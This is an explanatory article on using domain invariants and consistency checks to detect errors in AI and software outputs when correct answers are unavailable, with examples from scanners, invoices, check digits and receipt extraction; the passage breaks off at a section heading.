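# Domain invariants and consistency checks as oversight of AI when ground truth is missing

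## How can an output be shown to be wrong when nobody has the right answer?

A consistency check tests whether a system's outputs obey a rule that correct outputs must obey. For example, the items on a bill must add up to its total, and the probabilities of rain and no rain tomorrow must add up to one. Such a rule is called an invariant, meaning that it holds for the correct answers in its domain, whatever they are. When outputs break the rule, which is called a violation, at least one of them is wrong, and anyone can tell this without knowing the right answers. Statistical offices have automated such checks on survey forms since about the 1970s, and software testers developed their own version in the 1990s. Researchers now apply the same idea to AI models whose answers people often cannot grade.

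A fault in office scanners is a simple example. In July 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox machine and printed a copy. The plan showed each room's floor area in a box. Kriesel recounts in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that one room on the copy was labelled about 22 square metres, while the much larger room next to it was labelled 14. Both numbers were sharp and neatly laid out, and neither looked wrong alone. The BBC's *Confused Xerox copiers rewrite scanned documents, expert finds* reported that one label had changed from 21.11 to 14.13.

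To save space, the scanner's software cut the page into small image patches, stored one copy of any patches it matched as identical, and reused that copy across the page. A bad match put a clean 8 where the paper had a 6. Text recognition didn't cause the errors, since Kriesel had switched it off. That August, Xerox confirmed the bug, which was eight years old and affected hundreds of thousands of machines. Kriesel points out that wherever the software reused a patch in documents from those years, nobody can now prove from the scan which characters were on the original sheet.

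Those documents lack ground truth, meaning the correct answer against which someone could mark an output. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys how programmers cope without it. The survey defines ground truth as a purely conceptual judge that always gives the right answer, and adds that nobody can know it outside the most trivial cases.

Sometimes the right answer can be found, but finding it takes too much work. To verify a scanned census, staff have to compare the forms with the data by hand or type them in a second time, which CSPro Users' *Errors in censuses and surveys* describes as time-consuming. Sometimes the answer depends on a future event. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a forecast that Argentina would win the 2026 football World Cup. Nobody could tell whether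 that forecast was right until 19 July 2026, when Spain beat Argentina 1-0 in the final (PBS News, *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0*, 2026). Sometimes the model is better at the task than anyone who might check its work. Anybody can see which chess program won a game, but human players cannot reliably grade a single move by a program far stronger than they are.

These situations differ in whether anyone can get right answers to test a check against. Where answers are expensive, somebody can pay for a few hundred of them and measure how often the check goes wrong. A forecaster can wait for the outcome. When a model is more capable than its judges, there may be no way to get the right answers, even with money or time.

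### From a broken rule to a certain error

Fluri and colleagues put the reasoning in a general form. Let x₁, …, xₙ be some inputs, y₁, …, yₙ the correct answers to them, and f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) the outputs of a model f. A rule pairs a relation P on inputs with a relation Q on answers, such that

if P(x₁, …, xₙ) holds, then Q(y₁, …, yₙ) holds.

Nobody knows the y's. The tester picks inputs for which P holds and looks at whether Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) holds as well. Suppose it fails. If every output were correct, the outputs would simply be the y's, and Q would hold. So at least one output is wrong. No step of this argument uses the value of any y, which is why the method works without ground truth. (It does assume that a correct answer exists. For some legal and moral questions people dispute even that.)

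On Kriesel's plan, P is that one room is drawn larger than another, and Q is that its label must be the larger number. The labels 14 and 22 break Q. In the World Cup example, a team must survive the group stage to win the tournament, so its probability of surviving the group can't be lower than its probability of winning. A model that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of getting through the group has made a mistake. No set of probabilities over the possible courses of the tournament yields both numbers, and anyone could have established that in 2023. The result of the final is little help, since one lost match does not refute a 50 percent forecast.

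A violation does not show which output is wrong. The faulty label on the plan could just as well have been the 22. *The editing of statistical data* (De Waal, Pannekoek and Scholtus, 2011) describes the same difficulty at Statistics Netherlands. If a firm's form breaks the rule that profit equals turnover minus total costs, any of those figures may be wrong. Statisticians commonly follow Fellegi and Holt's 1976 principle of changing as few values as possible to make the record satisfy all the rules. The principle relies on the sensible assumption that errors are rare, but it doesn't prove which values are wrong, and a record with two errors can easily be "repaired" into a consistent record that is still wrong.

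The strength of the argument also depends on the rule. De Waal and colleagues distinguish hard rules from soft ones. A hard rule always holds for correct answers. For example, total costs must equal the sum of personnel, capital, transport and other costs. A soft rule usually holds, such as the rule that a firm's turnover per employee should not exceed ten times last year's figure. Breaking a soft rule justifies only suspicion and a closer look. Kriesel used one of each. The rule about room sizes is hard, provided that the plan is to scale and the viewer has judged the room sizes correctly by eye. The soft rule is that the numbers in a certain kind of cost table usually ascend, which is why it stood out when the scanner changed a 65 to an 85 in one. There may be good reasons for such a table to be in another order, so only the paper original could confirm the error.

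A check can reject a correct output, which is a false alarm, or pass a wrong one, which is a miss. Soft rules inevitably produce some false alarms. For example, a firm that has laid off nearly all its staff may well have ten times the usual turnover per head. Hard rules can also produce them when figures are rounded. Two costs of 1.4 million add up to 2.8 million, but in whole millions these figures become 1, 1 and 3, which fail a check that the costs sum to the total. The front matter of the Dutch paper includes the office's standard notice that totals may not match the sum of the separate figures.

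The usual remedy is a tolerance, the largest deviation that still counts as a pass. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026), a set of consistency tests for small AI models that sort texts and attach probabilities to fixed answers, sets it at 0.05. Suppose such a model gives probability 0.80 that a customer is asking for a refund and 0.25 that the customer is not. The sum is 1.05, which is over 1 by exactly the tolerance, so the pair passes. Now suppose the model gives 0.60 that a feature is failing and 0.66 that the feature is failing and the customer has also changed a setting. The combination can't be likelier than one of its parts, and the excess of 0.06 is above the tolerance, so the test fails. A tolerance also lets some errors through, since the 0.80 and 0.25 in the first example can't both be right.

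The literature uses "soundness" in two opposite senses. Fluri and colleagues call a test sound if every violation it finds is a real error, so it raises no false alarms. Barr and colleagues call a test sound if everything it accepts is correct, so it misses no errors.

### Any number of passes

A single violation of a hard rule proves that there is an error, but passing any number of checks does not prove that there is none. In an example from Barr and colleagues, a program is meant to compute the exponential function, eˣ. Since eᵃ times e⁻ᵃ equals 1 for every number a, a tester can run the program on 0.3 and −0.3 and multiply the results. If the product is not 1 (allowing for rounding), the program is faulty. But a program that mistakenly computed 2ˣ would pass this check for every number, because 2ᵃ times 2⁻ᵃ is also 1, even though its output would be wrong for every input except zero.

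Answers that satisfy Q can still be wrong, because Q rules out only some combinations of answers, and the remaining ones normally include many wrong combinations along with the right one. Testers also try only some inputs, so a model that passes may still violate Q on others. Fluri and colleagues note that proving a model consistent on all inputs is hard for most properties, whereas a single counterexample proves it inconsistent.

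A model can score high for coherence, the degree to which its probabilities obey a set of rules, without knowing anything about the subject. Feng ran 21 openly released models on a benchmark of 12,000 tests, built from 50 rules and 240 invented cases, and they scored between 56.5 and 83.9 out of 100 for coherence. Feng then added a reference model that ignores its input and spreads its probability evenly over the permitted answers. It scored 89.4, higher than all 21 models, although its accuracy was 39.8 percent, which is chance level. The 14 models built on text-generating networks got between 82.4 and 89.2 percent of answers right. The reference model scores well because it always gives 0.5 on a yes-or-no question, so the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one, and a combination of two statements is never likelier than either of them. It does break some rules. Given three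 options, it assigns each a third, but when a tester merges two of them, it assigns the merged option a half instead of two thirds.

### Where the rules come from

Most of the rules in use belong to one of three families, which differ in what the tester has to collect.

Arithmetic rules apply within a single output, so the tester needs nothing else to check them. The cost rule from the Dutch business survey is typical. De Waal and colleagues report that the annual survey of businesses has about a hundred variables linked by thirty or more such equations. Software that reads invoices can use the same kind of rule to check line items, tax and totals.

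Logical rules apply across several outputs, so the tester has to ask the model more than one question. In the World Cup forecast, for example, neither probability can be faulted until it is compared with the other. Fluri and colleagues wrote rules of this kind for chess programs, forecasts and legal decisions.

In a cross-source check, the tester compares the output with a record or reading that someone produced separately. Kriesel did this to find out how widespread the scanner fault was. He printed a page of numbers, scanned it, ran text recognition on the scan and compared the result with the numbers he had printed. Many sixes had become eights. But text recognition also makes mistakes, so he had to check the mismatches by hand to remove false alarms. The characteristic weakness of cross-source checks is that when two records of the same fact disagree, the error may be in the record used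 for comparison rather than in the output. In some checks, a mismatch may not be an error at all. Statistics Canada's *3.4 Processing* describes edits that compare a respondent's answers with those from the previous survey and flag dramatic changes, but a flagged answer may be correct because firms do sometimes change dramatically.

Asking the model the same question again and comparing the answers can also expose an error, but agreement is much weaker evidence of correctness than a pass on a domain rule. If a question has one correct answer and the model gives two different ones, at least one must be wrong. If the answers agree, they may still share the same error, as happened when Kriesel scanned the construction plan on two Xerox models. The WorkCentre 7556 inserted different wrong numbers on each of three runs, so anyone who compared two scans would have noticed the fault. The 7535 made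 the same errors every time, so even a thousand scans would have agreed on the wrong floor areas. Comparing neighbouring rooms still exposed the error, because a bigger room must have a bigger area however consistently the scanner repeats its mistakes.

AI models show the same split. Feng tested whether a model's answer to a question stays the same when other questions arrive in the same batch, and it did for 19 of the 21 models. But no model scored above 32.5 on the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must sum to one. With one style of negation ("Is it false that the answer to the following question is yes?"), only 7 percent of pairs passed on average. A model's answers can therefore be stable even when the probabilities it gives a statement and its negation can't both be right. Averaging many answers from a model that varies at random also makes the result more stable,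 but it doesn't remove an error that all the answers share.

### The oracle problem

Software testers had to check programs without knowing the right answer long before people worried about overseeing AI models stronger than themselves. They call a procedure that tells correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, a term that Barr and colleagues trace to William Howden in 1978. *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, by Liu, Kuo and colleagues, says the oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or when one exists but is too expensive to use. In her classic 1982 account of the problem, Elaine Weyuker observed that some programs are written because nobody knows the answer. Weyuker and Davis also proposed the pseudo-oracle, a form of cross-source check in which a second team writes the program independently and testers compare the outputs.

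*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) describes a way to check outputs using only one program. The tester takes a test that the program appears to have passed, assumes the program has a bug anyway, and derives new inputs whose outputs must be related to the first output in a known way. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points x and y in a network. In a large network, nobody can tell by inspection whether the returned route is the shortest. But if the program gives the distance from x to y as p, it must also give p from y to x. And for any point v on the returned route, the distances it gives from x to v and from v to y must add up to p. Chen and colleagues chose these relations to catch a particular bug, a failure to update the partial distances correctly, which would most likely cause a different error when the search starts from the other end.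 The reversal relation doesn't hold in a network with one-way links, but the relation for intermediate points still does.

In their simplest example, Chen and colleagues show that a faulty program can still give a correct output. A search program looks for the number 25 in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly reports position 6. The program has a bug that makes it skip one element whenever it moves to the upper half of the list, but this doesn't affect the search for 25. The tester then searches for its neighbours, 18 and 40, which must be at positions 5 and 7, and the program finds neither.

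Relations of this kind need not be numerical. Barr and colleagues describe tests of web search engines based on the fact that a search for pages matching either of two queries can't return fewer pages than a search for one of them. Finding such relations was mostly manual work when they wrote, and they called automating it the biggest challenge in the field. Fluri and colleagues present their own checks as metamorphic testing applied to questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge, not just hard to obtain. Their method still requires people to be able to verify that P holds for the inputs and whether Q holds for the outputs, even if they could not have produced any of the answers.

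## Which errors can an arithmetic rule detect?

A tester can work out in advance exactly which errors will pass an arithmetic rule. For example, an invoice might have two lines, for 120.00 and 31.00, a subtotal of 151.00, tax at 20 percent of 30.20, and a gross total of 181.20. Software reads the invoice and outputs these five amounts. Correct amounts satisfy three rules: the lines add up to the subtotal (the sum rule), the tax is a fifth of the subtotal (the tax rule), and the subtotal plus the tax equals the gross total (the gross rule).

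*Automatic correction of simple typing errors in numerical data with balance edits* (Scholtus, 2009) writes the rules of a business survey as a matrix, with a row for each rule and a column for each amount. The invoice's rules can be written the same way. A rule holds if the amounts, each multiplied by its number in that rule's row, add up to zero.

| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Subtotal | Tax | Gross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
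| Sum rule | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax rule | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −1 | 0 |
| Gross rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Call this matrix A and the list of correct amounts x, so that Ax = 0. Now suppose the software outputs x + e, where e lists the error in each amount and is zero wherever the amount is right. The tester computes

A(x + e) = Ax + Ae = Ae.

The residual, Ae, doesn't depend on the correct amounts, so the tester doesn't need to know them. It has one number for each rule, and an error is undetectable exactly when Ae = 0.

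### One wrong amount

If a single amount is wrong by d, the residual is d times that amount's column. No column is all zeros, so the three rules detect any error in a single amount, even an error of one cent.

The residuals often also show which amount is wrong. A wrong gross total breaks only the gross rule, and a wrong tax amount breaks the tax and gross rules. If the software misreads the subtotal as 157.00, all three rules fail, with residuals of −6.00, 1.20 and 6.00. Scholtus's procedure for finding the faulty value starts from the values that appear only in broken rules and works out what each would have to be to repair them. A subtotal of 151.00 would repair all three rules. No single tax amount would repair both the tax and gross rules, since one requires 31.40 and the other 24.20. Changing a line or the gross total would repair only one rule.

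This reasoning assumes that errors are rare. The subtotal of 157.00 could be correct if the first line were really 126.00, the tax 31.40 and the gross total 188.40, but then the software would have misread three amounts. If at most two amounts are wrong, the subtotal must be wrong.

The two lines have identical columns, so the rules can't distinguish an error in one from an equal error in the other. Reading 31.00 as 37.00 puts the sum rule out by 6.00 and leaves the other rules satisfied, and so does reading 120.00 as 126.00. To tell these errors apart, the tester needs another rule, that quantity times unit price equals the line amount. Suppose the invoice is for 4 items at 30.00 and 2 items at 15.50. If the software reads the second line amount as 37.00, that line breaks the new rule, because 2 times 15.50 is 31.00, while the first line still satisfies it. However, the software now has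 four more numbers it could misread, and the new rule won't catch every mistake in them. If the software reads "4 at 30.00" as "3 at 40.00", the rule still holds because both products are 120.00.

### Errors that satisfy all three rules

If the two line amounts are wrong by any numbers p and q, the sum rule still holds when the subtotal is wrong by p + q. The other two rules then hold if the tax is wrong by 0.2(p + q) and the gross total by 1.2(p + q). Every undetectable error has this form. A wrong reading therefore passes whenever it would be the correct reading of some other invoice. Since p and q can be chosen freely, five amounts under three independent rules (none of which follows from the others) leave a two-dimensional space of undetectable errors.

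The formula also gives the number of amounts that must be wrong for an error to go undetected. If p and q cancel, only the two lines are wrong. Otherwise, all three totals and at least one line are wrong. An undetectable error therefore involves two, four or five amounts.

Larger forms leave more room for undetected errors. Scholtus, in *Algorithms for Correcting Sign Errors and Rounding Errors in Business Survey Data*, gives an example with eleven amounts and five independent rules, which leaves six dimensions in which the amounts can change without breaking a rule. A form with a hundred amounts and thirty independent rules would leave seventy.

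A sum rule can't detect errors that cancel. If the software reads 120.00 as 121.00 and 31.00 as 30.00, the lines still add up to 151.00. Two unrelated misreadings will seldom cancel to the cent, but a single mistake can easily produce two errors that do. If the software swaps the two amounts between rows, one line is 89.00 too low and the other is 89.00 too high, so the total stays the same. The rule for quantity and unit price detects the swap, unless the software has moved those numbers to the wrong row as well.

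Arithmetic rules also can't detect a dropped line if the totals are recomputed without it. Suppose the software misses the second line and outputs a line of 120.00, a subtotal of 120.00, tax of 24.00 and a gross total of 144.00. Every rule holds, but the amount due is 37.20 less than the 181.20 shown on the invoice. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which this can happen. The system uses a language model to extract the amounts from a receipt or invoice, infers any missing amounts from the ones it has, and then tests the equations. If the model extracts only the lines, the system computes the totals from them, so the totals pass even if the model missed a line.

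Statistics Netherlands has a similar practice. When a firm fills in the items but leaves the total blank, the office adds up the items and treats any blank ones as zero. *Data editing* (Hoogland, van der Loo and colleagues, 2011) reports that this assumption is not always correct. The obvious remedy is to count a rule as passed only if the software read every amount in it from the page, but then the tester has to decide what to do about missing amounts. Hemmer and colleagues skip any rule with a missing amount, so a model that extracts fewer amounts is tested on fewer rules. They observe that the more fields a model tries to extract, the more likely it is to break a rule.

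The remaining example is an error of scale, in which the software loses every decimal separator and reads the invoice as 12,000, 3,100, 15,100, 3,020 and 18,120. All three rules still hold, because if Ax = 0 then A(100x) = 0 too. The rule for quantity and unit price also holds, since 4 times 3,000 is 12,000. Some documents use a comma where others use a full stop, and this confusion was the most common reason for a broken rule among the receipts that Hemmer and colleagues relabelled by hand. The rules can usually detect a separator error that affects only some of the amounts on a receipt, because it breaks a sum, but they miss one that affects every amount.

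A rule that contains a known amount would catch the error. For example, if the supplier always charges 5.00 for delivery, a reading of 500 is clearly wrong. Most invoices have no such fixed amount, so the tester has to look elsewhere for a known amount.

### How statistical offices catch errors of scale

Business surveys usually ask firms to report in thousands, and some firms give the full amount instead. Statisticians call this a unit measure error, or a thousand-error. Scholtus notes that the error affects every financial amount on the form but breaks few rules. Statistical offices therefore compare the form with figures from other sources.

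Hoogland and colleagues report that, for short-term statistics, Statistics Netherlands compares a firm's turnover with the firm's most recent earlier report, going back at most six periods. If the new figure is more than 300 times the old one, a program divides the turnover and its components by 1,000. In their example, a firm reports components of 3,148,249 and 936,142 and a total of 4,084,391. The components add up exactly to the total, but the earlier total was 4,040. The new total is about a thousand times as large, so the program changes it to 4,084. If a firm has no earlier report, the program compares its turnover with the previous period's median for similar firms and uses a threshold of 100.

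The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) sets an upper limit as well. In an example from ONS's *Thousand Pound Correction in Python*, the program corrects a figure if it is between 350 and 1,350 times the previous one. A return of 50,000,000 after one of 60,000 gives a ratio of about 833, so the program changes it to 50,000. It then divides all the other money amounts on the form by 1,000 without checking them, on the assumption that a firm that used the wrong unit once used it throughout. Hoogland and colleagues point out that several people may each fill in part of a long questionnaire, and only one of them may have used the wrong unit.

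These comparisons are soft rules, since a firm's turnover really can multiply, and they can also miss errors. If the firm made the same mistake last time and nobody corrected it, the ratio is close to 1 and the form passes, which is why Hoogland and colleagues stress that the office must already have checked the earlier figures. If the earlier figure is missing or zero and the office has no substitute for it, the ONS program does nothing. The thresholds also fit one particular error. An invoice that has lost its decimal separators is 100 times too large, so limits of 300 or 350 would let it through. A lower limit would catch it, but would also raise more false alarms when customers place big orders.

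### What a tolerance lets through

Because suppliers round their amounts, a tester has to allow a tolerance. The rules then miss any error that keeps every residual within that tolerance, not only errors for which Ae is exactly zero. They therefore no longer catch every case in which only one amount is wrong.

Hemmer and colleagues use a relative tolerance of 0.5 percent to allow for rounding that isn't visible on the document. For the gross total of 181.20, that is about 0.91. If the software swaps two digits and reads 182.10, the error is 0.90 and the invoice passes. The invoice would also pass if the software misread both digits after the decimal point in any way, because the error would be at most 0.79.

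A tolerance set as a percentage of the total can also be large relative to a single line. The sum rule here allows an error of about 0.75, so the software can read 31.00 as 31.70, which is more than 2 percent too high, without breaking the rule. On an invoice with a subtotal of 100,000, the same percentage allows an error of 500, so the software could leave out the whole 31.00 line undetected.

*Invoice math validation*, a published checking program, accepts a difference of up to 1 between the sum of the lines and the net total, and between net plus tax and the gross total. It would also accept 182.10, but because its tolerance is fixed, it would detect a missing line of 31.00 on an invoice of any size.

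The tester can also calculate how much tolerance rounding requires. An amount rounded to the nearest cent is off by at most half a cent. The gross rule contains three amounts, so rounding alone can put it off by at most 1.5 cents. A tolerance of 0.02 covers that and still rejects 182.10. A sum of 200 lines and their total needs a tolerance of about 1.00. However, suppliers don't always round to the nearest cent. Hemmer and colleagues found a small but noticeable number of receipts with excessive rounding or lines that didn't add up. A strict rule will raise a false alarm when the software reads such a receipt correctly.

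A tolerance can also help to identify an error. In one of Scholtus's examples, a firm reports financial revenue of 17, expenditure of 26 and a result of 10. The firm has evidently left out a minus sign, but restoring it gives −10, and 17 minus 26 is −9. A program can therefore identify the sign error if it allows a tolerance of two units, but not if it requires exact equality.

### Check digits

The amounts on an invoice obey rules because of what they mean, and nobody chose those rules to catch errors. But the designers of an identification number, such as a card or account number, can add digits solely to create a rule, and can choose one that catches the mistakes people commonly make when copying numbers.

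Most credit card numbers use a formula devised by the IBM scientist Hans Peter Luhn in the 1950s. It doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of ten. For the number 18127, this gives 7 + 4 + 1 + 7 + 1 = 20, so the number is valid. The formula catches any single wrong digit, because doubling and subtracting gives a different result for each of the ten digits. It never catches a swap of two digits with one digit between them, because it treats both positions the same way. Swapping the 8 and the 2 in 18127 gives 12187, which also has a total of 20.

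International bank account numbers (IBANs) use a stronger rule. The bank's software moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number from 10 for A to 35 for Z, and divides the resulting long number by 97. The remainder must be 1, so an error passes only if it changes the long number by a multiple of 97. A single wrong digit changes it by a number from 1 to 9 followed by some zeros, and swapping two neighbouring digits changes it by 9 times their difference followed by some zeros. Neither change is ever a multiple of 97, so the rule catches both kinds of error.

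The table shows what the two rules miss when someone miscopies digits. In the fourth row, 8,100 is the number of ways to replace a pair of digits with a pair that differs in both places.

| Copying error | Missed by Luhn's formula | Missed by the rule for IBANs |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong digit | None | None |
| Two neighbouring digits swapped | Only 09 for 90, or the reverse | None |
| Two digits swapped across a third | All | None |
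| Two neighbouring digits both wrong | 900 of 8,100 | 6 of 8,100 |
| A random number in place of the right one | About 1 in 10 | About 1 in 97 |

The six misses in the fourth row are 00 for 97, 01 for 98, 02 for 99, and the reverse of each, since no other two-digit numbers differ by 97.

These low rates apply only to copying errors. If the software picks the wrong account number from the page and copies it correctly, the number passes because it is valid for a different account. Similarly, the invoice with the dropped line passed because the output would have been right for another document. A fraudster can also calculate the check digits for any account.

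### Rules that leave only one answer

All these rules restrict the answer without determining it. Other tasks have a rule that only the correct answer satisfies, so a pass can be strong evidence of correctness. In matrix multiplication, for example, only one matrix H satisfies H = FG for given matrices F and G. The obvious way to test this equation is to do the multiplication again, but in 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that takes much less computation.

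To check whether a matrix H is the product of F and G, the tester picks a random list r of zeros and ones and computes Hr and F(Gr). The two results are always equal if H is correct, so if they differ, H is wrong. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the standard method of matrix multiplication takes a billion multiplications, while one round of the test takes about three million.

Suppose F has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and G has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). The correct product has rows (5, 5) and (10, 5), but a program returns (6, 4) and (10, 5). With r = (1, 1), the test adds up each row of the answer and gets 10 and 15. These sums are correct because the errors of +1 and −1 cancel, as they did on the invoice, so the test misses the mistake. With r = (1, 0), the test checks only the first column. It gets 6 and 10, but F(Gr) is 5 and 10, so the test detects the mistake.

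A wrong answer passes each round with a probability of at most one half. Let D = H − FG be the matrix of errors, and suppose one of its entries, d, is not zero. The test multiplies d by a random digit, either 0 or 1, and adds the result to the other terms in its row. Whatever the other terms are, changing that digit from 0 to 1 changes the row total by d, so at most one of the two choices can make the total zero and hide the error. Each further round with fresh random digits at least halves the chance of a miss, which is below one in a million after 20 rounds.

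This bound holds for every wrong answer, even one constructed to pass, as long as whoever constructed it can't predict the random digits. Repeating the invoice rules doesn't catch more errors, because an error that satisfies them once will satisfy them every time. Freivalds' test works because the tester already has F and G, which determine the whole answer. The three invoice rules don't determine the 120.00 or the 31.00. If the tester had both amounts from another source, such as the original order, the rules would determine the subtotal, the tax and the gross total.

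## How well do such rules work on invoices and receipts?

An arithmetic rule is useful only if the mistakes software makes tend to break it. To test this, researchers need documents already labeled with the right answers. Hemmer and colleagues ran a detailed test of this kind on shop receipts. In their best result, a model got at least one field wrong on 26 of every 100 receipts, and the checks caught 12 of those 26.

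### From a page to checked amounts

Their system first uses an ordinary text recognition program to find the words in the image and join them into one string. A language model then receives this text, the image if the model accepts images, and a schema, which is a fixed list of fields to fill in. The schema has 53 fields on three levels: the whole document (the gross total, for example), the line items, and sub-items that belong to a line, such as an extra topping on a pizza. The model outputs structured text and copies each amount as it appears on the page.

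The answer then has to pass three filters. The syntactic filter tests only the format. Every bracket must close, and every field must be there, with an empty value if the page doesn't show it. The models almost never failed this filter in ordinary runs.

The verbatim filter requires each extracted value to appear character for character in the recognised text, which is meant to stop the model from inventing values. If the model gives the tax as 30.20 and the text contains no 30.20, the output fails. But the filter doesn't check where on the page a value came from, so an output with the subtotal in the gross total field still passes. The filter can also reject a correct answer. If the text-recognition program misreads 31.00 as 37.00 and the model correctly reads 31.00 from the image, the output fails because 31.00 isn't in the recognised text.

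Finally, a program converts the amounts to numbers and calculates any missing ones it can, such as the tax from the net total and the tax rate. It repeats this until it can infer nothing more, then tests the equations with a tolerance of 0.5 percent. It also requires at least one line item, a gross or net total, and a tax rate between 0 and 100 percent.

### The official rules for electronic invoices

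Hemmer and colleagues had to write their own equations for receipts, but for electronic invoices in Europe, the standard EN 16931 prescribes the equations. OpenPeppol, an association that writes specifications for electronic invoicing, lists well over a hundred rules in its *PINT EN16931 aligned rules*, most of them about which fields and codes an invoice must contain. The table shows three of the arithmetic rules applied to an example from OpenPeppol's billing guide. A supplier charges for seven days at 400 euros, credits the buyer for three days at 500 euros, and adds 25 euros for insurance and 25 percent value added tax (VAT).

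| Rule | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BR-CO-10 | The stated sum of the lines equals the line amounts added together | 2,800 − 1,500 = 1,300 |
| BR-CO-13 | The total without VAT equals the lines, minus any discounts on the whole invoice, plus any charges on it | 1,300 − 0 + 25 = 1,325 |
| BR-CO-15 | The total with VAT equals the total without VAT plus the VAT | 1,325 + 331.25 = 1,656.25 |

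The standard also makes these checks stricter than they could be on a receipt. Rules BR-12 to BR-16 require every invoice to have at least one line and to state the sum of its lines, its totals with and without VAT, and the amount due, so a missing total is itself a violation. Under the billing guide, suppliers must round each line and each document-level amount to two decimals, and must not round again when they add up rounded amounts. The three sums therefore have to match to the cent, and a tester needs no tolerance for rounding. OpenPeppol's *IBR-CO-10* flags a violation of the line-sum rule as "fatal".

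But the standard applies to a data file that the supplier's software writes. A shop that prints a paper receipt can leave out the subtotal or round as it likes, so a system that reads receipts needs looser checks.

### How many errors the checks caught

Hemmer and colleagues used two public collections of receipts, CORD and SROIE. The existing labels were inadequate for arithmetic checks because SROIE's covered only the company, address, date and total, and CORD's didn't indicate whether a total included tax. One person relabelled both collections in a few days, correcting labels that broke the equations. This makes the ground truth slightly biased in favour of the checks, because the equations wouldn't have exposed a labelling mistake that satisfied them all.

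The first test used two small models from autumn 2024 with no training on receipts. The larger one, Pixtral 12B, which accepts images, got an F1-score of 69.0 on CORD. This score is out of 100 and falls when a model leaves fields out or fills them in wrongly. Of every 100 receipts, 44 passed all the filters, and their F1-score was a little higher, at 74.0. But document accuracy, the share of documents with every field correct, was very low among them, at 2 out of 44. For the smaller model, the text-only Ministral 8B, 25 receipts passed and none were fully correct.

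On SROIE, where the receipts have more complicated taxes and more unrelated text, neither model got any receipt fully right. The filters still accepted about 20 percent of Pixtral's outputs and 12 percent of Ministral's.

Hemmer and colleagues then fine-tuned Ministral by training it further on the correct labels. On CORD, its F1-score rose to 95.7 and its document accuracy to 74 percent. Of every 100 receipts, the filters accepted 85, of which 71 (83.5 percent) were fully correct and 14 contained an error. They rejected the other 15, of which 3 were correct and 12 were wrong. Hemmer and colleagues don't give these counts, but they follow from the published percentages, as do the rounded figures for SROIE.

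| Per 100 receipts, after fine-tuning | CORD | SROIE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 71 | 12 |
| Correct but rejected (false alarm) | 3 | 5 |
| Wrong and rejected | 12 | 48 |
| Wrong but accepted (miss) | 14 | 35 |

These rules are quite good for deciding which receipts a person should look at. A reviewer who opens the 15 rejected CORD receipts finds errors in 12, whereas 15 receipts picked at random would include about 4 with errors. But the rules are a poor basis for paying bills without review, because one in six accepted CORD receipts and three in four accepted SROIE receipts contain an error.

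### Correct receipts that fail

Even the corrected labels break the equations on 3.5 percent of the CORD receipts and 4.5 percent of the SROIE receipts. The most common reason is mixed-up commas and full stops. Other receipts fail because the schema can't represent them, such as one that prints a discount only as a percentage, or because a necessary amount has faded or lies outside the photograph. Faulty arithmetic by the shop is the least common reason.

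Better reading would fix only some of these failures. A model that copied a shop's faulty sum perfectly would fail the check, and one that "corrected" the sum would pass. The rules are hard for a correctly calculated receipt but soft for the model's task, which is to report what is printed on the receipt.

Most of the false alarms on SROIE come from the verbatim filter. Before any filtering, about 17 of every 100 receipts were fully correct. After the verbatim filter, about 12 were left, and the arithmetic then removed almost none of them. By Hemmer and colleagues' own percentages, the verbatim filter rejected more than a quarter of the correct outputs, although they write that requiring a verbatim match causes no significant problems in practice because text recognition rarely errs on such documents. On CORD, the filter rejected nothing from the fine-tuned model.

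### Rules that never run

Hemmer and colleagues don't report which errors went undetected. Some were probably in item names, which aren't part of any equation. Others were probably missed because the program skips any equation with a missing amount that it can't infer.

The program skips a check when an amount is missing because many receipts show no subtotal or no tax. If it counted a missing amount as a failure, it would reject correct readings of these receipts, and if it counted the amount as zero, the sums would often be wrong. But the program can't distinguish an amount that the shop never printed from one that the model overlooked. Requiring a gross or net total offers little protection, because the program fills in what it can before running its tests, and a total calculated from the lines appears to satisfy the requirement.

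This helps explain how 44 of Pixtral's receipts could pass when only 2 were fully correct. Hemmer and colleagues give it as the reason the accepted outputs fall well short of a perfect F1-score. One precaution would be to record how many equations the program tested on each receipt, counting only those in which the model had read every amount from the page. A receipt that passed one equation could then go to a reviewer, while one that passed eight could be accepted without review.

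Rules can also require certain fields to have a value. *PM3-KIE* (Kirsch, Allende-Cid and Rüping, 2025) combines the outputs of three older models using rules about how many values a field may have. It tests this system on DeepForm, a collection of invoices for political advertisements, and on FARA, a set of American registration forms for foreign agents. An advertising invoice must have exactly one contract number, gross amount, advertiser and TV station. Other fields, such as the advertising agency, may have one value or none.

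Their system penalizes sets of values that break these rules. It learns each rule's weight from labelled examples and chooses the set with the lowest total penalty. Suppose two models each give a contract number, and neither number gets much support. A system that judged each candidate separately might reject both and leave the field empty. The rule penalizes both leaving the field empty and accepting both numbers, so their system picks the better candidate.

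Document accuracy rose from 53.6 percent for the best single model to 58.3 percent on the advertising invoices, and from 79.0 to 82.9 percent on the registration forms. The rules about the number of values mattered most. Without them, accuracy on the invoices fell by 5.7 points, to slightly below that of the best single model. Removing the two language-model judges, which assess whether each value is plausible and has the right format, lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. However, a rule that a contract number must exist does not show which number is right. The system can choose only among values that at least one of the models proposed, so if all three missed the right one, it either fills the field with a wrong value or leaves it empty.

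### Trying again until the rules hold

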